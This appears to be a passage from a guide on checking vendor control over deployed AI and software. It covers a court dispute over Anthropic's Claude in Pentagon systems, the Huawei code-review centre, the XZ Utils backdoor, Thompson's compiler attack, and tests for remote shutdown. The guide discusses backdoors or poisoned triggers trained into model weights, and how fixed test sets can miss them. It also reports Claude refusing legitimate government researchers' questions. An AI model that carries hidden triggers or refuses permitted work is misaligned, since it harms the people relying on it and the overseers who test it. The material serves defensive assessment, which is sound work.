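By April 2025, Hugging Face and the security firm Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions and flagged 51,700 models as unsafe or suspicious. These flags identify files to examine and are not confirmed attacks.

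The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them, so it has no place for such instructions. The security firm Trail of Bits audited it in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. But models often come with helper scripts and example programs, and a safe format for the weights doesn't make those safe. The University of Oxford advises staff to scan the scripts as well, compare file fingerprints with the publisher's, and first run the model in an isolated environment without real passwords or patient data. Cutting off that environment's network access would also have stopped the attack Cohen found from reaching its outside address.

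### Four deployments compared

The place where a model runs determines which routes exist at all. The table assumes that the buyer has found no undisclosed connection.

| Deployment | Hard features that the architecture excludes | Hard features that remain | Soft features that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor hosts the model | None | Closed accounts, withdrawn models | All, including new weights, changed instructions and lower limits |
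| Another company's cloud hosts the vendor's model | Direct cutoff by the vendor, if the cloud company runs the model and controls the accounts | Cutoff by the cloud company; withdrawal of the model from its catalogue | New model versions, filters, limits, trained-in behaviour |
| The buyer's site, connected to the vendor | Loss of the model when the vendor's data centre closes, if the program fails open | Licence checks, remote shutdown, support logins, expiring certificates | Updates, remote configuration, trained-in behaviour |
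| The buyer's site, isolated, with fixed weights | Every shutdown that needs a message from outside | Expiry dates already in the software or its certificates | Trained-in refusals and triggers, withheld updates |

A buyer who uses an AI system through another company's cloud has to ask who operates the computers it runs on. Anthropic states that requests made through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, go to Anthropic's own infrastructure. A customer who chose Microsoft to avoid depending on Anthropic's computers would still depend on them.

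The program on the buyer's computer can also give the vendor a route into the system. When Claude Code uses a cloud provider, it does not fetch server-managed settings, and it leaves error reports and usage measurements off by default. Since version 2.1.126, however, usage measurements have been on by default in some cases where another company's platform runs Claude Code.

A connected system on the buyer's site can be almost as exposed to the vendor as a hosted one, because the vendor can update it. If the hospital blocks the connection, it will lose the triage program unless the program is designed to keep working when it can't reach the vendor.

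Isolating the system removes the most routes. Anthropic's claim that it cannot control Claude on classified networks rests on isolation, and The Register (2026) called that claim credible under certain conditions. But an isolated system can still stop on a date that the vendor set before delivery. An engineer can look for this by running a copy with the clock set several years ahead. Bringing in a new version on a disk also opens a route again, because the new files can contain anything the vendor has added since the last check.

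## Worked case: the dispute over control of Claude in Pentagon systems

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly because it feared that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic sued, so the Department had to file its reasons and Anthropic had to describe how it delivers the model. The court record shows how much the two sides could establish about vendor control.

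### How Claude ran on the Department's systems

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, on platforms that Anthropic's partners run. Judge Rita Lin described the arrangement in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026).

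Anthropic's role ends when it hands the model to the Department or its main contractor. Cloud providers and the Department then test the model's security and evaluate its answers before anyone may use it in operations. The testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and baseline models. Anthropic doesn't perform or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback.

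A deployed Claude model has fixed weights, and Anthropic cannot patch it like an ordinary program. It has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests and then completely replaces the old one. If the hospital had this arrangement for its triage model, the vendor's June update would have to wait until the hospital and its cloud provider had tested it.

Claude Gov also has fewer safeguards than the commercial version of Claude, which can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes block it. Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the scoring can't change what the model does.

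The contract banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the Department used the model, so it had no technical means of enforcing either ban. It later used this lack of access as its main defence against the claim that it could interfere with operations.

The Department accepted these terms for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and its files contain no record of a supply-chain concern about the company before 2 March 2026.

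### The Department's memorandum

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the bans.

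Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. The technical justification followed in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Its author, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that a new version could include changes the Department had not approved.

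Neither the memorandum nor the rest of the Department's file identified a route by which Anthropic could do any of this, such as an open connection or a support login. That is a serious gap, because the Department and its contractors ran the systems and were best placed to look for such a route.

Michael also treated the contract as a form of control, and wrote that the bans gave Anthropic an "operational veto". He later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception. An officer who respected the contract might well lose time making that call. But if the officer ignored the contract, Anthropic could not have stopped the model and might not have known.

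### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic answered with declarations signed under penalty of perjury, including one from its chief science officer and one from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Ramasamy explained the deployment and testing arrangements and said that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model or see the Department's prompts. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that the company told the appeals court the same thing.

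The declarations answer some of Michael's claims better than others.

| Michael's claim | Anthropic's answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could shut the model down during an operation | It has no access after delivery | Whether a cloud provider could do so |
| Anthropic could change the model during an operation | The weights are static | Changes that others make to the software around the model |
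| The model could drift | It cannot change by itself | Answers that go out of date as conditions change |
| The model could hide biases or backdoors | The Department and cloud providers test every version | Behaviour that none of the test prompts sets off |
| A new version could bring in unapproved changes | The Department decides when to deploy it | Anything the tests miss, and versions that Anthropic withholds |

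No independent inspector checked any of this for the court. Lin ruled by summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the important facts. She called Anthropic's account undisputed because the Department offered no evidence against it, and she held that Michael's unsupported assertions could not create a dispute. Anthropic's account could still be wrong, and Ramasamy worked for a company with billions of dollars in revenue at stake.

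The Department's failure to answer is still some evidence that Anthropic couldn't reach Claude Gov. If it could, the Department or its contractors might have been able to produce a network record, an account or a setting as proof. Instead, the Department's lawyers relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in their argument. The Department also mentioned an audit of its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but never claimed in court that the audit had found any. Lin's order doesn't include the audit's results, so we can't conclude that it was clean.

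Lin used the Ramasamy declaration as background on a subject that the Department's file did not cover. She wrote that her conclusion did not depend on it.

### From remote shutdown to a poisoned model

On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a model before delivering it.

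The system's design largely ruled out hard control by Anthropic, which had no connection through which to send a shutdown command. By contrast, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone in June because it hosted them. The declarations left some doubt about what the cloud providers could do.

The design did not rule out soft control, because anything Anthropic had trained into the weights would stay there, as it does in a downloaded model.

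Lin relied on the Department's tests here. She noted that the Department prompted each model with the scenarios in which it planned to use that model, and that it offered no evidence that this would fail to reveal planted vulnerabilities. That was enough to decide the case, but it is weaker than the evidence about remote access, because a developer who wanted to hide a behaviour could choose a trigger outside those scenarios. Lin's order doesn't describe any trial in which someone planted a backdoor to see whether the tests would catch it.

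The Department conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The remaining difference was that the Department no longer trusted Anthropic because of the company's public criticism and its questions about military uses of Claude.

This security reasoning makes some sense, because a buyer who can't fully check the weights depends on the vendor's honesty and may sensibly go elsewhere if they doubt it. Lin accepted that the Department could choose another supplier. But she found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage a model, and the Department's own behaviour suggested that it didn't believe this either. On 4 March, one day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Other parts of the government later worked with the company on its Mythos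 model, which seems unlikely if they expected sabotage.

### Two laws with different definitions of risk

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. According to Lawfare, these powers had only one publicly reported earlier use, in September 2025. The laws define supply-chain risk in similar words, but the outcomes of the cases depended on the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
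|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they may do it to | National security systems | Covered information-technology products |
| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
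| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin held that § 3252 is about covert acts and hacks. Congress wrote it in 2010 because it worried that suppliers would slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its restrictions openly and refused to drop them.

She also pointed out that many of the Department's software vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their updates. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly defended its terms. If that were enough, the Secretary could apply the label to any supplier he found too arrogant or difficult to trust.

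The Department had also broken procedural rules. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss this. The Department's own regulations called for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on Michael's instead. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She wrote that advance notice would have let Anthropic correct the Department's "core misunderstanding" of how the technology worked.

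The D.C. Circuit reached a different result, but its reasoning did not depend on a different account of the technology. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority thought Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic could not reach the model after deployment. On that view, the relevant control was already in the weights when the Department received them.

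According to the National Law Review, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude's design and operation by training in restrictions that kept it from doing certain tasks. In the majority's reading, the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" did not mean that every kind of manipulation needed a bad motive. In its later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic objected that under this reading the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

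Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but he thought § 3252 required one and § 4713 did not. The rulings can therefore both be right about their own statutes, though they conflict on other points. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the majority found that the exclusion followed from the contract dispute. Lin also held that the procedural errors might have changed the outcome, but the majority considered them harmless.

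The majority's evidence of unreliability was fairly thin. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of it. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential military operation would violate its terms of use.

Lin's order describes what appear to be the same events more mildly. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to get the model to answer. An unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation, and Amodei then confirmed that the company had no objection.

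The refusals show that a model can turn down a legitimate government user, even when nobody intended it to. They are weaker evidence about Claude Gov, which had different safeguards. The Department could have measured the problem by giving Claude Gov a large set of the lawful tasks it had planned, counting the refusals, and repeating the test on each new version. Lin's order contains no such figures. A low count would have weakened the Department's case about reliability, though it would not have ruled out a hidden trigger.

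### What the appeals ruling means for other vendors

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only deliberate subversion or deception. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith.

Lawyers writing in the National Law Review saw consequences for ordinary software companies. An online service that can cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government access, and a developer who can push updates could "manipulate" an application. If the lawyers are right, vendor update rights alone could support a designation, even if the vendor has never misused them.

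This is a prediction, since the court ruled only on Anthropic. The Secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. But those requirements constrained Hegseth little in this case. The majority let him make a "clean break" with Anthropic without checking, system by system, where Claude's restrictions would cause problems.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse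 (2026) expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin's injunction blocks the designation under § 3252, but the Department can still exclude Claude from its contracts under § 4713. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, according to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract. Some contractors may therefore remove Claude everywhere, including from systems unrelated to the Department's operational concerns.

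## Review the source code and check that the program was built from it

If the vendor lets the hospital read the source code, the text its programmers wrote, reviewers can learn what a licence check does when it gets no reply, or what a remote setting can change, without waiting for either to happen. The hospital's server runs a program translated from source code into machine instructions, so the findings apply to that program only if someone shows that it was built from the code the reviewers read.

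### How a source review works

Most vendors treat source code as a trade secret and don't hand over copies. They may instead let named reviewers read it on machines with no internet connection, in a room that the vendor or a neutral party controls. Reviewers who can only read code on a screen can't run their own tools on it or build the program from it, so the hospital should ask for the complete code, including the scripts and tools that turn it into a program, and for the right to review new versions.

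Reviewers usually start by finding the places where the program opens a connection, checks a password, reads the date, fetches settings or starts another program, and then work out what makes the program reach each one. In the triage program, a comparison between today's date and a fixed date could be an expiry check. A password written into the code could belong to a support login that no contract mentions. Reviewers also look for ordinary errors, because an intruder can use an accidental hole as easily as a planted one.

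Automated tools help reviewers get through large amounts of code. Static analysis tools examine code without running it. The simple ones search for functions that often cause security flaws, and the better ones trace data through the program, such as from an incoming message to the command that uses it. Other tools look for old copies of public libraries with published flaws. All of these tools raise false alarms, and they are poor at judging what code is for. No standard rule would flag a line that lowers a patient's score when the postcode starts with certain letters, but a nurse who understood the line would object to it.

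Reading code by hand is slow. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour and works 2,000 hours a year would need about 15 months to read the 512,000 lines of Claude Code that Anthropic exposed by mistake, and Anthropic would release many new versions in that time. Reviewers therefore read the sensitive parts themselves, leave the rest to tools and, after the first review, focus on what has changed. Focusing on changes works only if the vendor keeps them small and records them clearly.

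### How to match the program to the code

A compiler translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Engineers use hashes to check that the vendor compiled the same code that the reviewers read. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the hash of "hello" is 64 characters long and starts with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes mean identical files.

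For the triage program, the check would go like this:

1. The reviewers calculate the hash of the complete source package they have read and write it down.
2. An engineer sets up a clean machine with exactly the tools and versions that the vendor used, confirms the hash of the source package, and builds the program.
3. A colleague does the same on another machine. If the two program files have the same hash, the build is reproducible, at least under these conditions.
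4. The engineer copies the installed program from the hospital's server and calculates its hash on a separate computer, because a tampered server could report a false one.
5. If this hash matches the one from the hospital's own build, the hospital has shown binary equivalence: the program in use is the one that the reviewed code produces.

Honest builds often fail this test. A compiler may write the build time or a folder name into the file, or process files in a different order each time. The vendor's digital signature also causes a difference, since the hospital can't recreate it without the vendor's secret key. Engineers can remove the signature from a copy before comparing, and use the same clock time and folder names for both builds. They then have to explain every difference that remains. Tor Browser and Bitcoin Core developers have long had several people build each release independently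 and compare the results.

A match applies only to one version of one file. It doesn't cover code that the program downloads after it starts, or settings that it fetches from the vendor. If the reviewers missed a backdoor in the source code, the hospital's matching program contains that backdoor too.

### Britain's Huawei centre

The British government did not fully trust Huawei, so it had experts read the company's code. Under a 2010 agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. After a parliamentary committee reviewed the arrangement, the National Security Adviser recommended a supervisory body, the HCSEC Oversight Board, which began work in 2014.

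Huawei owned the centre and agreed its budget, but the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, approved its programme of work. The head of the NCSC chaired the Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Permanent staff needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young checked that Huawei's headquarters could not interfere, but they did not assess the technical work.

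The centre aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, it had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and completed 39 product evaluations and three evaluations of larger network set-ups that year. That is nearly a year of one employee's work per evaluation, although the staff count includes people who managed the centre or built its tools. Huawei's products were too large and complex for the analysts to examine without these tools.

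The code was poor. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone and internet companies, including default passwords and memory errors in parts of the system that the public could reach. It also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the newer of which should have reflected Huawei's efforts to improve. The older version contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a public encryption library, in four versions. The newer had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten published flaws, some dating back to 2006.

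The centre also examined the compiled program on a circuit board that handled outside traffic, and counted its calls to functions that copy data without checking whether the data fit. Huawei's own rules discouraged or banned these functions.

| Type of function | Calls to safe versions | Calls to unsafe versions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | Over 5,000 | Over 600 | About 11% |
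| Copying text | Over 1,400 | Over 400 | About 22% |
| Formatting text | Over 2,000 | Almost 200 | About 9% |

The source code alone would have made the software look better than it was. In some places, Huawei's programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one. A reviewer searching for the names of unsafe functions would have missed these calls. The Board thought that developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Some had also switched off warnings from static analysis tools when they shouldn't have.

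The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused these defects. That judgement covered only the flaws the centre had found, so the centre could still have missed a backdoor or taken one for a mistake.

### Why the centre could give only limited assurance

The centre first tried to match Huawei's programs to their source code in 2011, but it did not have all the code because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the parts for features that British companies had bought, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). That may have been innocent, but the centre could not check the missing code for a hidden command. Huawei sent the products' code again by December 2017, and the HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2018 that every new package contained more code than before.

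The centre had the complete code but could not reproduce the builds. The NCSC and the centre asked Huawei to analyse four products from different parts of the company, and the analysis showed that all of these product lines had the same problem. After much work, Huawei and the centre repaired the build process for one of the four. British companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

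The centre found several causes. Huawei compiled its programs on virtual machines (simulated computers) that still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some compilers were long out of support and could turn the same source into different programs. Some components had identical version numbers but significantly different contents. A hash comparison would therefore fail even if every engineer were honest, so a failure could not show whether anyone had tampered with the program. The NCSC had demanded better control of these processes in 2010, and Huawei had rejected a report on the problems in 2016.

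The HCSEC Oversight Board's public conclusions changed as these problems became clear. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the Board was still satisfied with the assurance that the risks to national security had been sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", explaining that it could not be sure the code in Banbury was the code running in British networks, and that Huawei's poor engineering would keep producing new flaws.

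| Year of work | Product evaluations | Progress on matching programs to source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One of four pilot products had a repeatable build |
| 2018 | 39 | The centre was still checking Huawei's other pilot builds |
| 2019 | 42 | The centre confirmed matches for eight product builds |
| 2020 | 24, during the pandemic | Huawei supplied eight builds that met the NCSC's standard |

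The eight matches in 2019 were progress, since they showed that the centre had inspected the programs in use. But Huawei had produced them through a special project for Britain, and the NCSC doubted that Huawei would continue doing this. Four British companies were also using five different versions of the same 5G base station, so the centre had to analyse each version separately. Huawei's patches were so large that reading only the changes saved little work.

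Patches can also create new problems. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections. Huawei fixed them on time, but its patch added a command that switched off other protective checks. A buyer that reviews the original version but installs patches without reading them can miss such a change. A matching hash would not have revealed the command either, because the command was in the source code.

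Huawei said in its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) that it took the concerns very seriously and would use them to improve its engineering. It had promised to spend $2 billion over five years. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) credited the company with fixing all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020, but found that quality had not improved overall to the standard the NCSC expected. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks.

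Huawei also promised matching builds for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. The public record does not show whether it kept that promise. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that the government had published no annual report since 2021. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the government later replaced the Huawei oversight committee with arrangements inside the department.

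The centre's record is encouraging about what skilled reviewers can find, but less so about how much they can rule out. Even with vetted staff, government backing and, eventually, the full code, the centre took about eight years to confirm its first set of matches across several products. Huawei's build process was unusually bad, so a small AI vendor with modern tools might manage the same step in days. But a hospital can't pressure a vendor as the British government could.

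### Code in the release that was not in the repository

Even complete source code can come in two versions. Many open-source projects keep their code in a public repository, where anyone can see each change, and separately publish release packages for people who want to build the program. In 2024 an attacker exploited the difference between the two in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include.

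The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed useful work for more than two years and become one of the project's maintainers. Early in 2024 Jia Tan hid a backdoor in two releases, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. The harmful code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, but the build script that activated it was only in the release packages. When someone built the software for certain Linux systems, the script extracted the hidden code from the test files and added it to the finished library.

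On some systems, the program that handles remote logins loaded this library, which let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on the machine. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in March 2024 after he noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

Even a careful reading of the public repository would have missed the script that triggered the xz Utils backdoor, because the script was only in the release package. Reproducible builds would not have helped either, because two engineers who built that package would both have got the backdoor, with matching hashes. Checking the digital signature would also have missed it, because Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the backdoor, was entitled to sign releases.

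Comparing the release package with the repository would have exposed the altered script. The comparison also turns up harmless differences, because release packages for this type of project normally include automatically generated files that the repository lacks. A buyer can avoid this problem by building from the repository. For the triage program, the hospital should require the reviewers and the builders to use one package with one recorded hash, and should ask what every unreadable file in it is for.

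### When the compiler adds the backdoor

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an attack that leaves no trace in the source code. It relies on the fact that programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the old compiler to build the new one.

Thompson first changed the source code of a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the login program's source would see nothing wrong, but they could still find the trick in the compiler's source.

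Thompson then added a second trick, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler. After building this compiler once, he could delete both tricks from the source. Anyone who then used the tampered compiler to build a new one from the clean source got another tampered compiler. Thompson concluded that nobody can fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves.

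The attack defeats the hash procedure if everyone uses the same compiler. The hospital's and the vendor's builds of the triage program would both contain the backdoor, and their hashes would match.

David Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a countermeasure called diverse double-compiling. He first published it in 2005 and gave a formal proof in his 2009 doctoral thesis, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. The method needs a second compiler from a different origin.

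Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source code, and *T* the second compiler. Write C(*X*, *s*) for the program that compiler *X* produces from *s*. If *A* is honest and came from compiling its own source, then C(*A*, *s*) = *A*. The check has two steps:

- Compile *s* with the second compiler to get *B* = C(*T*, *s*).
- Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, to get *D* = C(*B*, *s*).

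*B* and *A* should behave the same, since both carry out the instructions in *s*, although their code will differ because *T* translates *s* in its own way. Given the same source, they should produce the same output, so *D* should be identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's tricks, *D* will normally differ from *A*, because the tricks are not in *s* and *T* did not add them.

The proof assumes that *T* contains no hidden routine that affects this particular compiler, although *T* may have other faults. It also assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input and that both compilers interpret *s* the same way. The engineers also need the correct source and build settings, and a computer that runs the test and compares the files correctly.

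Wheeler showed that the method worked on real compilers, including the widely used GCC, and that it detected a deliberately corrupted one. Ordinary compiler bugs can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove sabotage. To make a corrupted compiler pass the test, an attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in compatible ways, which is hard. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read that source.

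### Two billion lines

The United States considered source review for TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. TikTok had proposed that Oracle, an American cloud company, inspect its code. In 2024, TikTok challenged a law that required ByteDance to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The government told the court that TikTok's source code had 2 billion lines. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years.

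At 200 lines an hour, reading that much code by hand would take 10 million hours, or three years' work for nearly 1,700 people. Oracle presumably planned to rely heavily on tools. The programmers would also keep changing the code during the review, so the findings would describe an out-of-date version of the app.

TikTok replied that its draft agreement with the government included other protections. Oracle would compile the app itself from the code it had inspected, American users' data would stay in Oracle's cloud, and the government could have the service suspended if TikTok broke the agreement. TikTok also complained that officials had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the draft.

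The offer to let Oracle compile the app addressed the matching problem well, because if the reviewer builds the program and controls its installation, nobody has to prove afterwards that the vendor used the same code. But there was still just as much code to review, and the courts upheld the law despite the offer. Reviewers could reduce the work by reading only the code that handles personal data or network connections. That would not resolve the government's other worry, that China could influence which videos Americans see, because a recommendation system's choices also depend on what it has learned from data.

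### What a source review covers in an AI product

The hospital's triage system has the same limit. A source review can cover the program that loads the model, the licence check, the code that fetches settings, the standing instructions, and the scripts that come with the model. Some of this is easier to match to its source than Huawei's equipment was. Much AI software is written in Python, which can run directly from its source text, so the hospital can compare the installed text with the text the reviewers read. Python programs still rely on compiled libraries for heavy calculations, and those need the full procedure.

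No programmer wrote the model's weights, and no reviewer can read them line by line. The nearest thing to their source code is the training data, the training program, and every setting and random choice in the training run. Few vendors release all of this, and reviewers could miss one poisoned example among millions of documents. They might still find something explicit in the training program, such as a rule that rewards the model for refusing certain requests.

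Checking the weights by rebuilding them would mean training the model again, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model. Even then, the hashes would probably not match. Training spreads calculations over many chips, and small differences in the order of additions change the rounding. These differences grow over a long run, so two runs usually end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either. Engineers can make some training runs repeat exactly, but only with the same software and usually the same type of hardware.

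A hash can still confirm that the hospital is running the same trained weights that someone tested. If the vendor hosts the model, the hospital has no file to hash, and the vendor could show reviewers one program while running another. Even if the hospital has a local copy, reviews every line of the triage program, matches it to the installed version and confirms the weights' hash, the model could still rank patients lower whenever a particular word appears in their notes.

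## Test the running system for remote access and remote shutdown

The hospital can test its triage system without seeing the source code. Tests can also find things that a code review misses, such as an unlisted modem or a setting that the vendor's server sends after installation. Testers change one condition at a time, such as the date or the network connection, and check whether the system's behaviour changes.

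### Record what the system sends

Engineers should run the tests on a spare server with the same software and invented patient records, because some tests may stop the system permanently. They should save a copy of the disk before each test so they can return to the same starting point.

They then record all traffic for several weeks, including nights, a restart, a support session and an update, and check every destination against the list of routes they made earlier. A tampered server could leave connections out of its own logs, so the recording device has to sit on the cable between the server and the rest of the network.

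Most of the traffic will be encrypted, so the recording will show where and when each message was sent and how large it was, but not what it contained. To read the contents, engineers can route the traffic through their own computer and install a certificate that makes the server trust it. Some programs accept only the vendor's certificate, which prevents both criminals and the customer from reading the traffic this way. The hospital can ask for a test version without this restriction, but it would then be testing a different program from the one it uses.

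Recording traffic on the server's network cables misses any device with its own radio. Engineers can put the server in a shielded room and scan for transmissions, but a mobile modem normally transmits only after it has found a network, so it may not transmit there. They can set up a small test base station in the room to give the modem a network to join.

The engineers should also open the case and compare every chip on the circuit boards with the maker's parts list. Antennas and SIM holders are easy to recognise, but a SIM can also be a tiny chip soldered to the board. Comparing the server with a second one from another dealer may reveal a part that someone added during delivery, but it won't reveal one that the maker puts in every unit.

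### Cut the connection and change the conditions

Next, the engineers block the network and see what stops working. They should keep it blocked for longer than the longest interval between licence checks, since a one-week test can miss a program that checks every 30 days. The hospital should also ask the vendor to cancel a test licence, because a program may keep running when the licence server doesn't respond but stop when the server replies that the licence is cancelled.

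To test for a shutdown triggered by a date, the engineers cut the server off from outside time services so that they can't correct its clock, then move the clock forward one day at a time. After each step, a script restarts the program and has it rank a few invented patients. Covering five years takes about 1,826 steps, or a little over six days at five minutes per step. A single jump of five years would find an expired licence but could miss a condition that holds for only a few weeks. The engineers should also leave one copy unused for a while, because some locks count idle days.

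Location is harder to fake. A device with a satellite receiver calculates its position from radio signals, and engineers can transmit false signals to it in the shielded room. A server usually has no such receiver, but its software can infer the country from the internet address, the time zone or the hospital's name in the settings. The engineers can change each of these in turn.

Testers should also replace a part, such as a network card, with another of the same model and check that the system still starts. Software can read serial numbers and reject a part that the vendor didn't install.

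Finally, the engineers save an update file, install a newer version, and then offer the old file to the system again. The old file's signature is still valid, so a system that checks only signatures will accept it and reopen any security hole the newer version closed. They then change one byte of the file and try again. If the system installs the altered file, it may accept code from anyone who can imitate the update server, as the Contec patient monitor did.

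### Repeat the same prompts after every change

An AI product also needs a fixed set of prompts that the engineers run before and after each change. For the triage model, this could be 500 old cases with the names removed.

Some models give different answers to the same prompt even when nothing has changed, so the engineers should run the test set twice before an update to measure this variation. If 6 of the 500 patients change rank between those two runs and 31 change rank after the update, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The engineers should then check which patients moved and in which direction. Ordinary retraining could cause 31 scattered changes, but the vendor should have to explain why 31 patients from one district all moved down.

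The hospital should also run the test cases with the network blocked, the clock moved and the location changed, because a vendor could make the answers worse without stopping the system. It should keep the cases secret from the vendor, which could otherwise preserve the answers to those cases and degrade the rest. If the vendor hosts the model, it sees every prompt, so the hospital should mix the cases into ordinary requests.

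A fixed set of test inputs can't reveal behaviour that depends on a trigger missing from the set, so searching a model for triggers is a separate task.

### Ruter's test of a Yutong bus

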